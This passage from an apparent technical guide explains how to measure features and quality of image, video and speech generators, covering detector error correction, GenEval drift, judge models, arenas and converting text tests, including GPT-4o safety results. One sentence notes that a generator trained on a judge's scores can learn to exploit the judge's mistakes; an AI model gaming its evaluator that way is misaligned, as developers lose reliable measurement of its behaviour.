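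The developer has to choose the cutoff. Suppose clips in the right voice usually score around 0.85 and clips in other voices around 0.40. A cutoff of 0.75 would catch nearly every wrong voice but might also flag the right voice when the speaker whispers or laughs. A cutoff of 0.50 would raise fewer false alarms but miss more good imitations. The developer should choose the cutoff on one set of labelled clips and measure the errors on another, because a cutoff tuned to one set will perform better on that set than on new clips.

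### Human labels

People can judge a feature before anyone has built a detector for it, and developers use these judgements to test the other methods. In *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call human evaluation the gold standard but note that it is expensive and hard to reproduce. Labellers also disagree, so a developer needs a written definition with borderline examples, and at least two people should label part of the sample independently.

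The label's meaning must also be clear. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) points out that a generated person has no gender identity, only a gender that viewers perceive. A label for such a picture is correct if it matches the gender viewers perceive, which might differ between groups of viewers.

### Features that exist only across frames

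To measure flicker in a video, a program can compute the average brightness of each frame and then the average change from one frame to the next. To measure camera movement, it can use optical flow, an estimate of how each small patch of the picture moves between frames. When the camera moves forward, patches move outward from a point near the centre, and when it turns sideways, they mostly move in the same direction. Averaging the outward movement over a clip measures the camera's slow forward drift. People walking through the scene distort this measurement, so the program should rely on the background where it can.

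A program can use face embeddings to check whether a character's face changes during a video. It compares the embedding of the face in the first frame with those from later frames, and a steady fall in similarity suggests that the generator is drawing a different person.

A clip in which nothing moves would get perfect scores for both flicker and facial consistency. If a new version appears steadier, the developer should check that its clips don't just contain less movement. A detector that looks at one frame per second will miss most flashes that last a single frame. The 240 frames of one clip are not independent observations, so the sample size for a rate is the number of clips.

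### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Two numbers describe the mistakes of a yes/no detector. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of outputs with the feature that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of outputs without the feature that it leaves unflagged. The observed rate combines correct flags and false ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

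Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. The denominator measures how informative the detector is. When it is zero, the detector flags outputs with and without the feature equally often, so no formula can recover the true rate.

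The correction matters even for good detectors. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) collected hand labels for about 9,000 faces from each of two generators. For one generator, a gender classifier with about 97% accuracy misestimated the share of women by 4.98% of the true value. A correction based on the same relation reduced the error to 0.62%.

Suppose a detector for stray goblins flags 12% of the pictures from an image generator's old version and 17% of those from its new version.

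| Pictures | Observed rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 12% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 8.2% |
| New version, assuming the old error rates | 17% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 14.1% |
| New version, with its own error rates | 17% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 8.75% |

Suppose the new version draws more gnarled tree roots, which the detector mistakes for goblins, so that specificity falls to 0.90. The true goblin rate has then risen by only about half a percentage point. An estimate that uses the old error rates shows a much larger rise, almost all of which comes from the detector. This is evaluator drift, in which a test loses accuracy because the outputs it grades have changed, and it has also affected GenEval.

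Specificity matters most when a feature is rare, as the example of GPT-4o's voice classifier showed. If 0.1% of items have a feature, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others makes about half of all detections false, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026). Low sensitivity leads to undercounting. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a language model that checks the work of text agents, warns that an observed rate of zero from a weak detector doesn't put any limit on the true rate.

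### When error rates change between versions

A detector's error rate has differed between versions of the same image generator. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 13,200 faces each with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, naming a gender in every prompt. When the prompt contained no descriptive adjective, DeepFace correctly classified the gender of 51.1% of the women from version 2.1 and 76.5% of those from 3.5. For men, the figures were 99.6% and 100%. A developer who used DeepFace to measure the share of women would therefore see it rise between these versions even if the true share had not changed.

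This weakens a comparison in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), which used DeepFace on 8,000 pictures of people at work from four Stable Diffusion versions. The measured share of men was 77.3% for version 2.1 and 70.1% for version 3 Medium. One of the researchers labelled 50 images drawn from all four versions and agreed with DeepFace on 48. That makes errors as large as those in the Doh study unlikely here, but it can't rule out smaller ones that differ by version. If DeepFace missed 24% of the women from version 2.1 and none from version 3, that alone would produce the difference. Such an error would mislabel only about 7% of the pictures from version 2.1, or roughly one of the dozen or so in the labelled sample.

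Balestri gives no error rates for DeepFace either, but the results limit how wrong it can have been. The Doh study found that DeepFace rarely mistakes men for women. If that holds here, DeepFace must have recognised at least about 72.5% of the women generated for the prompt "someone" to report 72.5% women. If it recognises women equally well for the other prompts, women make up at most about 41% of GPT Image 1.5's people, so men are still the majority.

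A detector's overall error rate can change when the mix of images changes, even if its error rate for each kind of image stays the same. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that an attractiveness classifier misclassified 23% of generated female faces and 9% of male ones. If a new version of the generator drew more women, the classifier's overall error rate would rise.

Using one version's error rates for another can even reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with two text models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but with shared error rates, the correction put it 33 points behind under one judge model and 22 points behind under another. Separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the intervals were too wide to be useful because both judges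 were poor at grading Gemma's answers.

### Measuring a rate for each version

To measure a feature, a developer should draw a random sample of outputs from every version, using the same prompts, and have people label them without knowing which version made each one. Labelling only the flagged outputs would reveal the false alarms but none of the misses. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancies recorded in police crash reports, stresses that how researchers draw a sample determines which error rates they can estimate. For a rare feature, a developer can label more of the flagged outputs and weight each label by the number of outputs it represents.

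The labels give a sensitivity and a specificity for each version. Because these are estimates too, the margin of error must include their uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n outputs, θ is the corrected rate, a is sensitivity and b is specificity. The labelled sample contains m₁ outputs with the feature and m₀ without it. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance, though Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples.

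In the goblin example, suppose the detector checks 20,000 pictures from the old version, and people label 500 of them and find goblins in 41. The corrected rate is 8.2%, give or take 2.4 points. Ignoring the uncertainty in the detector's error rates would shrink the margin to about half a point, which is far too narrow.

However, simply counting the goblins in the 500 labelled pictures also gives 8.2%, with the same margin. The correction formula saves work mainly when a developer can reuse error rates, which is the risky case. A method called PPI++ makes better use of new labels by starting from the hand count and adjusting it with the detector's results:

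rate = hand-labelled rate + λ × (detector's rate in all outputs − detector's rate in the labelled sample)

The program chooses λ to minimize the variance, and λ approaches zero when the detector is uninformative. In the goblin example, PPI++ reduces the margin to about 1.7 points. PPI++ was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, although it overstated Gemma's lead in biology.

For each version, the developer should report the observed rate, the number of labels, the sensitivity and specificity, and the corrected rate with its margin of error. The difference between versions needs its own margin. With 500 labels for each version, PPI++ would estimate a rise in goblins of about half a point, give or take 2.6 points, so the developer could not tell whether goblins had become more or less common.

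## Scoring overall quality without a correct answer

A detector can only measure a feature that someone has already thought of. Developers also want to know whether a generator's outputs are good overall, but a request for a dog on a beach has no single correct picture to compare them with. Text generators have the same problem. Developers have long scored translations with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Lan and colleagues point out that a few reference answers can't cover the many good replies to an open-ended request. Expert-checked references may not help much either. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a study of answers to 62 questions, found that automated similarity metrics explained less than 2% of the variance in human judgements.

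Developers therefore also use methods that need no reference for each output. They compare a large set of outputs with a set of real examples, test whether outputs follow their prompts, use a judge model (a language or multimodal model that scores outputs or chooses between them), or collect people's votes. All of these methods exist for text too, but some work much better than others when applied to pictures and sound.

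### Distances between collections

To compare a collection of generated pictures with a collection of real ones, a program first computes an embedding of every picture. It then describes each collection by the mean of its embeddings and by a covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. The Fréchet distance combines the two:

distance = |m_r − m_g|² + Tr(A + B − 2(AB)^(1/2))

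Here m_r and m_g are the means of the real and generated embeddings, A and B are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. A lower result is better.

Suppose each embedding is a single number. The real pictures have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The variances are 1 and 2.25, so the distance is 1 + (1 + 2.25 − 2 × 1.5) = 1.25. The shifted mean contributes 1 and the wider spread contributes 0.25. A generator that drew the same average dog every time would have a mean of 0 and no spread, so its distance would be 1. The measure can therefore reveal a lack of variety that nobody could see in a single picture.

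The formula works for any medium, given a network to produce the embeddings. For images, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses embeddings of 2,048 numbers each from Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) traditionally uses VGGish, a network trained to classify the soundtracks of online videos. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) uses a network trained to recognise human actions in clips. Lan and colleagues also list a text version, the Fréchet BERT Distance, which uses embeddings from the language model BERT.

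That choice determines which differences affect the score. As with a search by embedding, FID may barely respond to a faint yellow cast. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) object that FID assumes features learned from image categories can represent realism, and they consider it unsuitable for pictures made from open-ended prompts. FVD has a similar weakness. A network can often recognise swimming from the water in a single frame, so its embedding may reflect the look of the frames more than the quality of the movement.

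The mean and covariance also leave out much of how a collection's embeddings are distributed. Suppose the real embeddings follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while half the generated ones are −1 and the other half are 1. The means and standard deviations match, so the distance is zero, even though the generator makes only two kinds of picture.

Small samples make the distance too large. Two random samples from the same collection have slightly different means, and the formula adds up the squared differences for every number in the embedding. If the 2,048 numbers were independent and each had a variance of 1, the first term alone would average 2 × 2,048 / n for two samples of n pictures. That is about 4.1 for 1,000 pictures and 0.08 for 50,000, although the true distance is zero. Errors in the covariances add more. A developer therefore can't compare an FID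 from 1,000 pictures with one from 50,000. Researchers often use tens of thousands of items, which is practical for images but rarely for video.

Newer measures replace the embedding, the formula or both. The Kernel Inception Distance keeps the Inception embeddings but compares individual pairs:

distance² = average k(real, real) + average k(generated, generated) − 2 × average k(real, generated)

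The function k measures how similar two embeddings are. If the program doesn't compare each item with itself, the formula gives zero on average for two samples from the same collection, whatever their size, though small samples still give noisy results. CMMD, a measure from 2024, applies the same formula to embeddings from CLIP, which learned from captions and so covers far more than 1,000 categories. Researchers have proposed similar replacements for audio and video, including the Kernel Audio Distance and JEDi.

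Developers still have to choose real examples for all of these measures. A generator that makes excellent watercolours will score badly against a collection of photographs. Lan and colleagues also note that a score for a whole collection is much coarser than a judgement of single outputs or pairs. If FID gets worse after an update, the developer knows that the pictures have changed relative to the real ones, but needs detectors to find out how.

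### Prompt-following and evaluator drift

Whether an output contains what the prompt asked for is an easier question than whether it is good. A program can check some instructions to a text generator exactly, such as a limit of 50 words. For speech read from a script, a developer can transcribe the recording and compute the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the script

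This also counts the speech recogniser's mistakes. For pictures, nearly every check needs a detector.

*GenEval* (2023) introduced the benchmark on which GPT-4o scored 0.84. It has 553 prompts that ask for one or two everyday objects, sometimes with a colour, a number from two to four, or a position. An object detector finds and outlines the objects in each picture. To check a colour, the program hides the background and uses CLIP to match the object to a colour name. To check a position, it compares the coordinates of the boxes around the two objects. The position check works badly for a suitcase under a table, because the boxes overlap even when the picture is right.

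When GenEval was new, it agreed with human judgements on 83% of the images in a test, and on 91% of those where all the human labellers agreed. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether that was still true by comparing the share of images that people accepted with the share that GenEval accepted. The comparison used 23,226 human labels for images from eight generators, with three people judging each image.

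| Image generator | GenEval's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval's scores for the oldest generators were within about 3 points of the human scores, but the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was 17.7 points. Papers often claim progress based on gains of 2 or 3 points. GenEval also ranked Gemini below Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked it first. GenEval may have misjudged more pictures than these gaps suggest, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pictures partly cancel out in the total scores.

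In an example of evaluator drift, Kamath and colleagues show an object detector mistaking a table generated by Bagel, a 2025 model, for a bench. The detector was trained on COCO, a photograph collection where dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them.

Rewriting the prompts also changed the error. With longer, more detailed prompts, the gap for the generator Flux.1-dev grew from 10.1 to 15.7 points, while Gemini's shrank from 17.7 to 14.6. A developer who changed only the prompt-rewriting stage could therefore see the score change partly because of the detector.

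An audit in *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) points the same way but is weaker evidence. The paper describes a system that checks a generated picture against its prompt, then edits it or tries again. GenEval marked 227 of the system's pictures as wrong. The researchers had GPT-5.5 review them, and it judged 190 (83.7%) to be right. These included all 19 pictures where the prompt asked only for one or two objects, but just 29 of the 41 where it asked for an object in a given colour. If GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, the system's GenEval score would rise from 90.0% to about 98%.

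No people took part in that audit, and GPT-5.5 may have been too lenient. The researchers also had a reason to doubt GenEval, since two rival methods had scored above 96% on it, although the researchers left their own reported score unchanged. The audit covered only pictures that GenEval had rejected, and GPT-5.5 overturned 83.7% of those rejections. That figure doesn't measure what share of all correct pictures GenEval rejects, or how often it accepts wrong ones.

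### Replacing the detector with questions

GenEval 2 uses 800 harder prompts, such as one for four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows. Each has between three and ten parts, counting objects, attributes, numbers and relations. In place of an object detector, a multimodal model, Qwen3-VL, answers one question about each part. The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, takes the probability p that the model assigns to the correct answer and averages it over the N parts in one of two ways:

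arithmetic mean = (p₁ + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean = (p₁ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

If a picture gets two parts right and one wrong, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43. The geometric mean penalises a single failure more heavily, which suits a test of whether the whole picture is right.

Kamath and colleagues tested how well the geometric mean separates pictures that people accept from those they reject. When they compared one picture of each kind, the accepted one had the higher score about 94.5% of the time. The figure was 92.4% for a rival method based on a single question about the whole prompt. But a method that ranks pictures well can still give scores that are too high or too low overall. People accepted 31.0% of Gemini's pictures as entirely correct, while the pictures' average geometric-mean score was 44.6%. Human judgments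 and automatic scores were much closer on the share of individual parts that were right, at 84.4% and 82.8%.

The researchers found that multimodal models drift too when they repeated the test with three versions of Qwen, released between August 2024 and September 2025. When the model answered one question about the whole prompt, its agreement with people was high for image generators older than itself and lower for newer ones. Asking separate questions about each part of the prompt reduced this drop, perhaps because a question about one object, such as a cow, is easier even when the style of picture is unfamiliar. Replacing the model to keep up with new pictures means that new scores can't be compared directly with old ones, so it makes sense to run both models on the same pictures for a while and have people label a sample.

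*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a study of self-improving image generators, still runs GenEval with the original detector. It also estimates how much scores vary by chance. With one picture per prompt, the typical error in its prompt-following score was about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2 klein, so a 2-point improvement measured that way could easily be noise. Using four pictures per prompt halved the error.

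### Single scores and choices between pairs

Developers of text generators often have a judge model rate each answer separately from 1 to 10 (single scoring) or choose the better of two answers (paired scoring). Both methods work on pictures and video if the judge is multimodal. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared them on pairs of outputs for which people had already chosen the better one. For single scoring, the output with the higher rating counted as the judge's choice. The table gives the share of pairs on which Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model, agreed with people.

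| Task and test set | Single scores | Paired choices |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation, GenAI-Bench | 49.1% | 60.5% |
| Image editing, GenAI-Bench | 73.4% | 83.9% |
| Image editing, EditScore-Bench | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Video generation, GenAI-Bench | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| Video generation, VideoGen-RewardBench | 57.0% | 61.5% |

Other judges also improved, except for a model trained specifically for judging, which fell from 75.0% to 73.3% on EditScore-Bench. Paired choices were also more stable. Over five runs on the same material, Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect consistency, 0 for chance) rose from 0.73 to 0.86 on GenAI-Bench and from 0.58 to 0.71 on EditScore-Bench.

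Ties may explain part of the improvement. When Li and colleagues allowed the judge to declare a tie, it did so for nearly 40% of the pairs in which people saw a clear winner, and it matched the human choice only 54.9% of the time. When they required it to choose, it matched 83.9% of the time. If its other choices stayed the same, about three-quarters of the choices that replaced ties matched the human choice. Separate ratings on a short scale also produce many ties, which hide preferences that a forced choice can reveal.

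Judges can favour whichever picture comes first, so Li and colleagues have the judge compare each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the judge picks the same picture both times, that picture wins. Otherwise the pair counts as a tie, so a preference for the first position can't decide the result. This requires twice as many judgements.

The study's most striking figures are weaker evidence than the table above, where the same judge used both methods. Rankings from paired choices had a correlation of 0.86 with the human votes on LMArena, a public voting site, compared with 0.36 for rankings from single scores. But the comparison covered only seven image editors, so moving one or two of them in the rankings would change either figure considerably. The judges also differed, as GPT-4.1 gave the single scores and Qwen3-VL 8B made the paired choices.

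A paired choice shows which output is better, but both may be bad. Yes/no checklists avoid that problem and still don't require the judge to apply a numerical scale consistently. *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of generators that combine several reference pictures, found that different judge models agreed much more on checklists than on numerical scores. That makes checklists more reproducible, although the judges may still disagree with people.

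### Questions that need evidence

A judge's accuracy depends on how difficult its questions are. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) tested this in *GenOlympiad* with prompts for things that are hard to draw, such as 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. They had 41 people answer 365 questions about pictures from five generators, three people per question, and took the majority answer as correct. Their automated system, which uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the majority answer on 348 questions, or 95.3%.

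That system gathers visual evidence before the model judges the picture. To count dice, it draws a box around each one, checks whether the boxes are in the right places, and tries again if they aren't. An ordinary program then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. On 117 questions that needed this kind of evidence, the judge agreed with people 91.5% of the time with the boxes and lines, but only 68.4% of the time when the researchers asked it directly. The 95.3% therefore doesn't show how well Gemini would do if a developer simply asked it whether a picture was correct.

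When the system can't find the evidence, it drops the task from the score. This happened more often with weaker generators, with a correlation of −0.92 between the rate of dropped tasks and the final score across the systems tested. Some of the dropped pictures were probably failures, for example because the objects were too garbled to find, so the published scores may be too high for the weaker generators. The checks also require a lot of computation, averaging 59.5 model calls per picture.

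Hu and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-5.6 and GPT-4.1 and found that each pair of judges agreed on more than 96% of the questions. Gemini and the highest-scoring image generator, Nano Banana Pro, both come from Google, and this agreement makes it less likely that Gemini's judgements were biased towards Google's models, though all three judges could still make the same mistakes.

### Judges of video and speech

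The video results in the GenArena table are lower than the best image-editing results. When choosing between two clips, a model trained for judging agreed with people on 78.6% and 78.8% of the pairs in the two video tests, which was better than Qwen3-VL. A judge that receives only a few frames from each clip can miss motion faults, so a developer should test it on clips with known motion faults as well as on ordinary pairs.

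Developers can judge a voice with a model that accepts sound, or train a network to predict listeners' ratings. Such networks learn from ratings of existing synthetic voices, so they are prone to the same drift as GenEval's detector. A voice with a new kind of fault, such as an unwanted change of speaker halfway through a sentence, may get a high score because each half sounds natural. Agreement figures for images are little evidence of how well a judge detects such faults, so developers need to compare its choices with listeners' choices on the voices they generate.

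A judge needs more checking still if developers train a generator on its scores, because the generator can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Arena ratings

Public voting sites, often called arenas, show a visitor two outputs for the same prompt without naming the models and ask which is better. LMArena began with text and now covers images too. The site turns the votes into ratings with a formula of the kind used for chess players:

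chance that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i) / 400))

R_i and R_j are the two ratings, and a program finds the values that best fit all the votes. Li and colleagues list LMArena image-editing ratings of 1325 for Nano Banana (another name for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) and 1250 for FLUX.2 dev. The 75-point gap means voters would prefer Nano Banana about 61% of the time. They would prefer it to Step1X-Edit, rated 1014, about 86% of the time.

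The method works for pictures without changes, and people can compare two pictures faster than two long answers. But only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions the same, so the ratings can't show whether the models as a group are good. For example, if every image generator gave its pictures a yellow cast, no model would lose votes for it.

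A single rating can also hide a generator's weakness at one kind of output. Suppose voters prefer one generator's portraits 90% of the time and its diagrams 30% of the time. If votes are split equally between the two, it wins 60% overall, the same as a generator that wins 60% on each. Someone who needs diagrams and relies on this rating would choose the wrong generator.

GenOlympiad reports a real example of such a split. GPT-6 Astra, which made its pictures by writing code for a web page, met every hard requirement in 40.5% of the scored tasks, compared with 14.9% for OpenAI's image generator GPT-Image-2.5. But a judge model rated GPT-Image-2.5 higher for visual appeal, at 5.51 compared with 4.61 for Astra. Nano Banana Pro had the best GenOlympiad score of the image generators but placed only in the middle of three arena rankings, perhaps because voters care more about how good a picture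 looks than whether it has the right number of dice.

MDMR-Bench scores models separately on following the instruction and on avoiding unrequested changes. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 90.3% on the first, 56.8% on the second and 77.5% overall. Seedream 4.0 had almost the same overall score, 77.8%, but scored 69.7% on avoiding unrequested changes. That difference matters more than the overall scores to a developer concerned about a model's habits.

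Mun and colleagues asked people about quality and prompt-following separately, which can reveal a trade-off that a single question could not. They made 800 pairs of pictures, each with one from EPIC and one from another method. Twenty-five volunteers judged the pairs without knowing the methods, and each pair was judged in three sessions. Against T2I-Copilot, EPIC was preferred 52.0% of the time for quality and 47.7% for following the prompt, counting each tie as half a preference. Neither result differed significantly from an even split, so they aren't evidence of a trade-off.

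The researchers also accounted for the three ratings of each pair not being independent. Even with 600 ratings for each rival method, the margins of error were close to 4 percentage points. Detecting small differences in quality therefore takes many prompts, and asking more people about the same few pictures is a poor substitute.

### Listening tests

Researchers have long tested synthetic speech by asking people to rate clips from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) and averaging the ratings into a mean opinion score. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, 400 independent ratings give a 95% margin of error of about 0.1. The real margin is usually wider, because the same listener rates many clips and some listeners are stricter than others.

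Mean opinion scores from different tests are hard to compare. Listeners rate each voice relative to the others they hear, so the same voice might score 4.2 among poor voices and 3.7 among excellent ones. Developers can reduce the problem by including the same few recordings in every test and checking whether their scores change. They can also ask listeners which of two versions of a sentence sounds better, which avoids the scale but gives only a relative result.

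In MUSHRA, another common design, listeners compare several versions of one passage side by side and rate each from 0 to 100. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original and deliberately damaged copies. The organisers can then exclude listeners who don't rate the original highly. Engineers developed the method for audio compression, where the original is the correct answer. For a generated voice, a recording of a person reading the same script can replace the original, although another reading could be just as good. A newly generated song has no original to compare it with.

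Sound takes time to judge. Comparing 1,000 pairs of ten-second clips takes more than five and a half hours of listening, and 1,000 pairs of three-minute songs would take 100 hours. Using excerpts saves time, but listeners can then miss that a song loses its tune after two minutes.

Arenas and listening tests can also miss habits that annoy people only when repeated, because people usually judge one output or one pair at a time. A loud breath before the chorus may sound expressive in one song but tiresome in twenty. Similarly, a reader might enjoy the first mention of a goblin but tire of later ones. To find out whether people mind a habit, a developer has to present several outputs from the same version together and ask about the set.

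## Converting text tests into speech and image tests

Listening tests and votes take a lot of people's time, but developers of text models already have large collections of questions with known answers or fixed grading rules. They can reuse these by giving the questions to a model that answers in speech or pictures, converting its output to text, and grading it as before. OpenAI has done this for speech with GPT-4o and for pictures with ChatGPT Images 2.5.

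### Testing GPT-4o by voice

For GPT-4o, OpenAI converted the written questions in its existing tests into recordings with its speech synthesiser, Voice Engine. OpenAI fed each recording to GPT-4o and scored only the words of the spoken answer. For safety tests, it ran its usual rule-based text classifier on a transcript. It made exceptions for tests of the sound itself, such as those for voice imitation.

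OpenAI published safety results in the main part of the system card and more detailed results in an appendix. A score of 1.0 is perfect.

| Safety measure | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Main results: answer is not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Main results: harmless request is not refused | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Appendix: answer is not unsafe | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Appendix: harmless request is not refused | 0.89 | 0.91 |
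| Appendix: sexual content involving minors | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Appendix: non-violent illegal activity | 0.97 | 1.0 |

OpenAI concluded that refusals learned in text carried over strongly to speech, and the small differences between the two support this. In the main results, however, unsafe answers rose from 5% in text to 7% in speech. OpenAI doesn't give the number of questions, but with 500 independent questions in each form, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 percentage points, so the rise could be chance. OpenAI also doesn't explain why the appendix scores are higher.

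A safety score can be misleadingly high if the synthesiser garbles a dangerous question, because a harmless reply from GPT-4o still counts as safe. A developer can check for this by asking the model to repeat some of the questions.

OpenAI also varied the voice asking the questions, using three of its preset voices and 27 samples of English speech by people from many countries. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, GPT-4o did slightly but not significantly worse with the 27 voices than with the preset ones. Its refusals did not vary with the voice.

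The evidence of transfer doesn't cover everything OpenAI tested in text. In a text-only test, GPT-4o answered 89.4% of one set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 78.2% for its predecessor. OpenAI said further work was needed to test whether such results carry over to speech.

### What the conversion loses

Some text questions become unclear when read aloud. "One over x plus two" could mean 1/x + 2 or 1/(x + 2), and a listener can't hear the indentation that determines what Python code does. OpenAI avoided such tasks or rewrote them, reasoning that people were unlikely to speak them to ChatGPT. Even with the remaining questions, a wrong answer could result from an error by either GPT-4o or the speech synthesiser.

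Synthetic recordings are also cleaner than real conversations, which have background noise and people talking over each other. OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions made GPT-4o's safety behaviour less reliable. The scores in the table may therefore be higher than the model would get in a phone call on a busy street. A developer could mix recorded noise into the same questions at several volumes and measure how the refusal rate changes.

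Scoring only the words of a spoken answer ignores its tone, accent and voice. For example, it would miss the non-native accent that red teamers heard when GPT-4o spoke languages other than English.

Some risks of speech models have no text test to convert. For example, OpenAI had to write new tests for requests to identify a person by voice. GPT-4o refused 98% of the requests it should have refused, up from 83% for an early version.

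Spoken words may also affect people differently from written ones. OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of text and voice in separate experiments and rated the risk as narrowly medium for text and low for voice. In the voice study, which had more than 3,800 participants, GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human recordings did. The experiments used different methods, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of voice.

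### Benchmarks of the gap between text and speech

GPT-4o's safety scores barely changed in speech, but tests of knowledge and reasoning often show larger losses. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) measures the loss by giving the same model both versions of a test:

gap = score with written questions − score with spoken questions

It also tests a pipeline in which Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribes the question and a text model answers it. If the pipeline does much better than the speech model, the words could be recovered from the recording, and the speech model probably had trouble using them.

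*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) tested four models on written and spoken versions of the same questions. The models always answered in text, so only the form of the question changed. All four did worse with spoken questions. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 12.8 points lower on BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles. A pipeline that first transcribed the questions with Whisper recovered 7.5 of those points. Transcription errors may explain some of the rest, since Whisper got 4.65% of the words wrong in a check of 200 questions.

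Most of the overall gap came from one kind of puzzle, about who is lying, so the average is weak evidence about other tasks. On another test, SpeechMMLU, the pipeline did worse than giving the audio directly to Qwen2.5-Omni. On 2,420 questions from a third test, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with speech than with text alone, partly because the recordings contained clues missing from the text.

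*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap and introduces a benchmark called VERA. The researchers started with about 22,000 questions from five text tests. One language model removed questions that needed a diagram or required the listener to remember too much, and another rewrote the rest for speech, for example by changing "≥" to "greater than or equal to". After a quality check, 2,931 questions remained. The researchers checked 200 by hand and found that they had kept their meaning.

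GPT-4o graded transcripts of the answers and agreed with people on 97.8% of a sample of 1,000. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the systems.

| System | Maths | Science | Long documents | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text, low effort | 74.8 | 42.2 | 80.8 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o, text | 10.4 | 21.7 | 12.2 | 37.5 |
| GPT-realtime, voice | 6.1 | 13.0 | 9.3 | 27.4 |
| LiveAnswer, voice pipeline | 59.1 | 31.7 | 0.2 | 31.0 |

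Lin and colleagues emphasise the gap in maths scores between GPT-5, at 74.8%, and OpenAI's voice model, GPT-realtime, at 6.1%. But GPT-5 is far stronger than GPT-4o even in text, and GPT-realtime solved only five fewer of the 115 maths problems than GPT-4o did. The researchers deliberately chose strong text models for comparison, because a voice model is built to respond quickly even when it receives text. They acknowledge that this comparison can't isolate the effect of speech. The gap instead shows how much accuracy a user lost in 2025 by talking to OpenAI's voice model rather than typing to its best text model.

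In LiveAnswer, GPT-5 does the reasoning and a faster model turns it into a spoken answer. The system scored 15.7 points lower in maths than GPT-5 did in text, which Lin and colleagues attribute largely to the faster model. It scored almost zero on long documents, because those questions require an exact string of text and the faster model rephrases. Tests that require exact wording are poor candidates for conversion, since the grader can reject an answer that might satisfy a listener.

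Speaking can also reduce the quality of what a model generates. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) compared models that generate only speech with models that also write an internal stream of text. It measured perplexity, which is higher when a passage is less probable under a language model. Transcripts from the speech-only models had much higher perplexity, and adding the internal text closed much of the gap. The two kinds of model differed far less on short sequences of speech sounds, so the speech-only models had learned the sounds of words better than they had learned to form sensible passages. If a voice model writes internal text, a developer can save it and compare it with a transcript of the audio. An error that appears only in the audio arose in speaking.

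### Capability tests answered in a picture

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to track capabilities that could cause severe harm. Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, OpenAI adapted existing language-model tests of biological and cyber capability for the image model. It told the model to draw a picture containing a scratchpad with its reasoning and a final answer, then graded only the final answer, using the original test's criteria.

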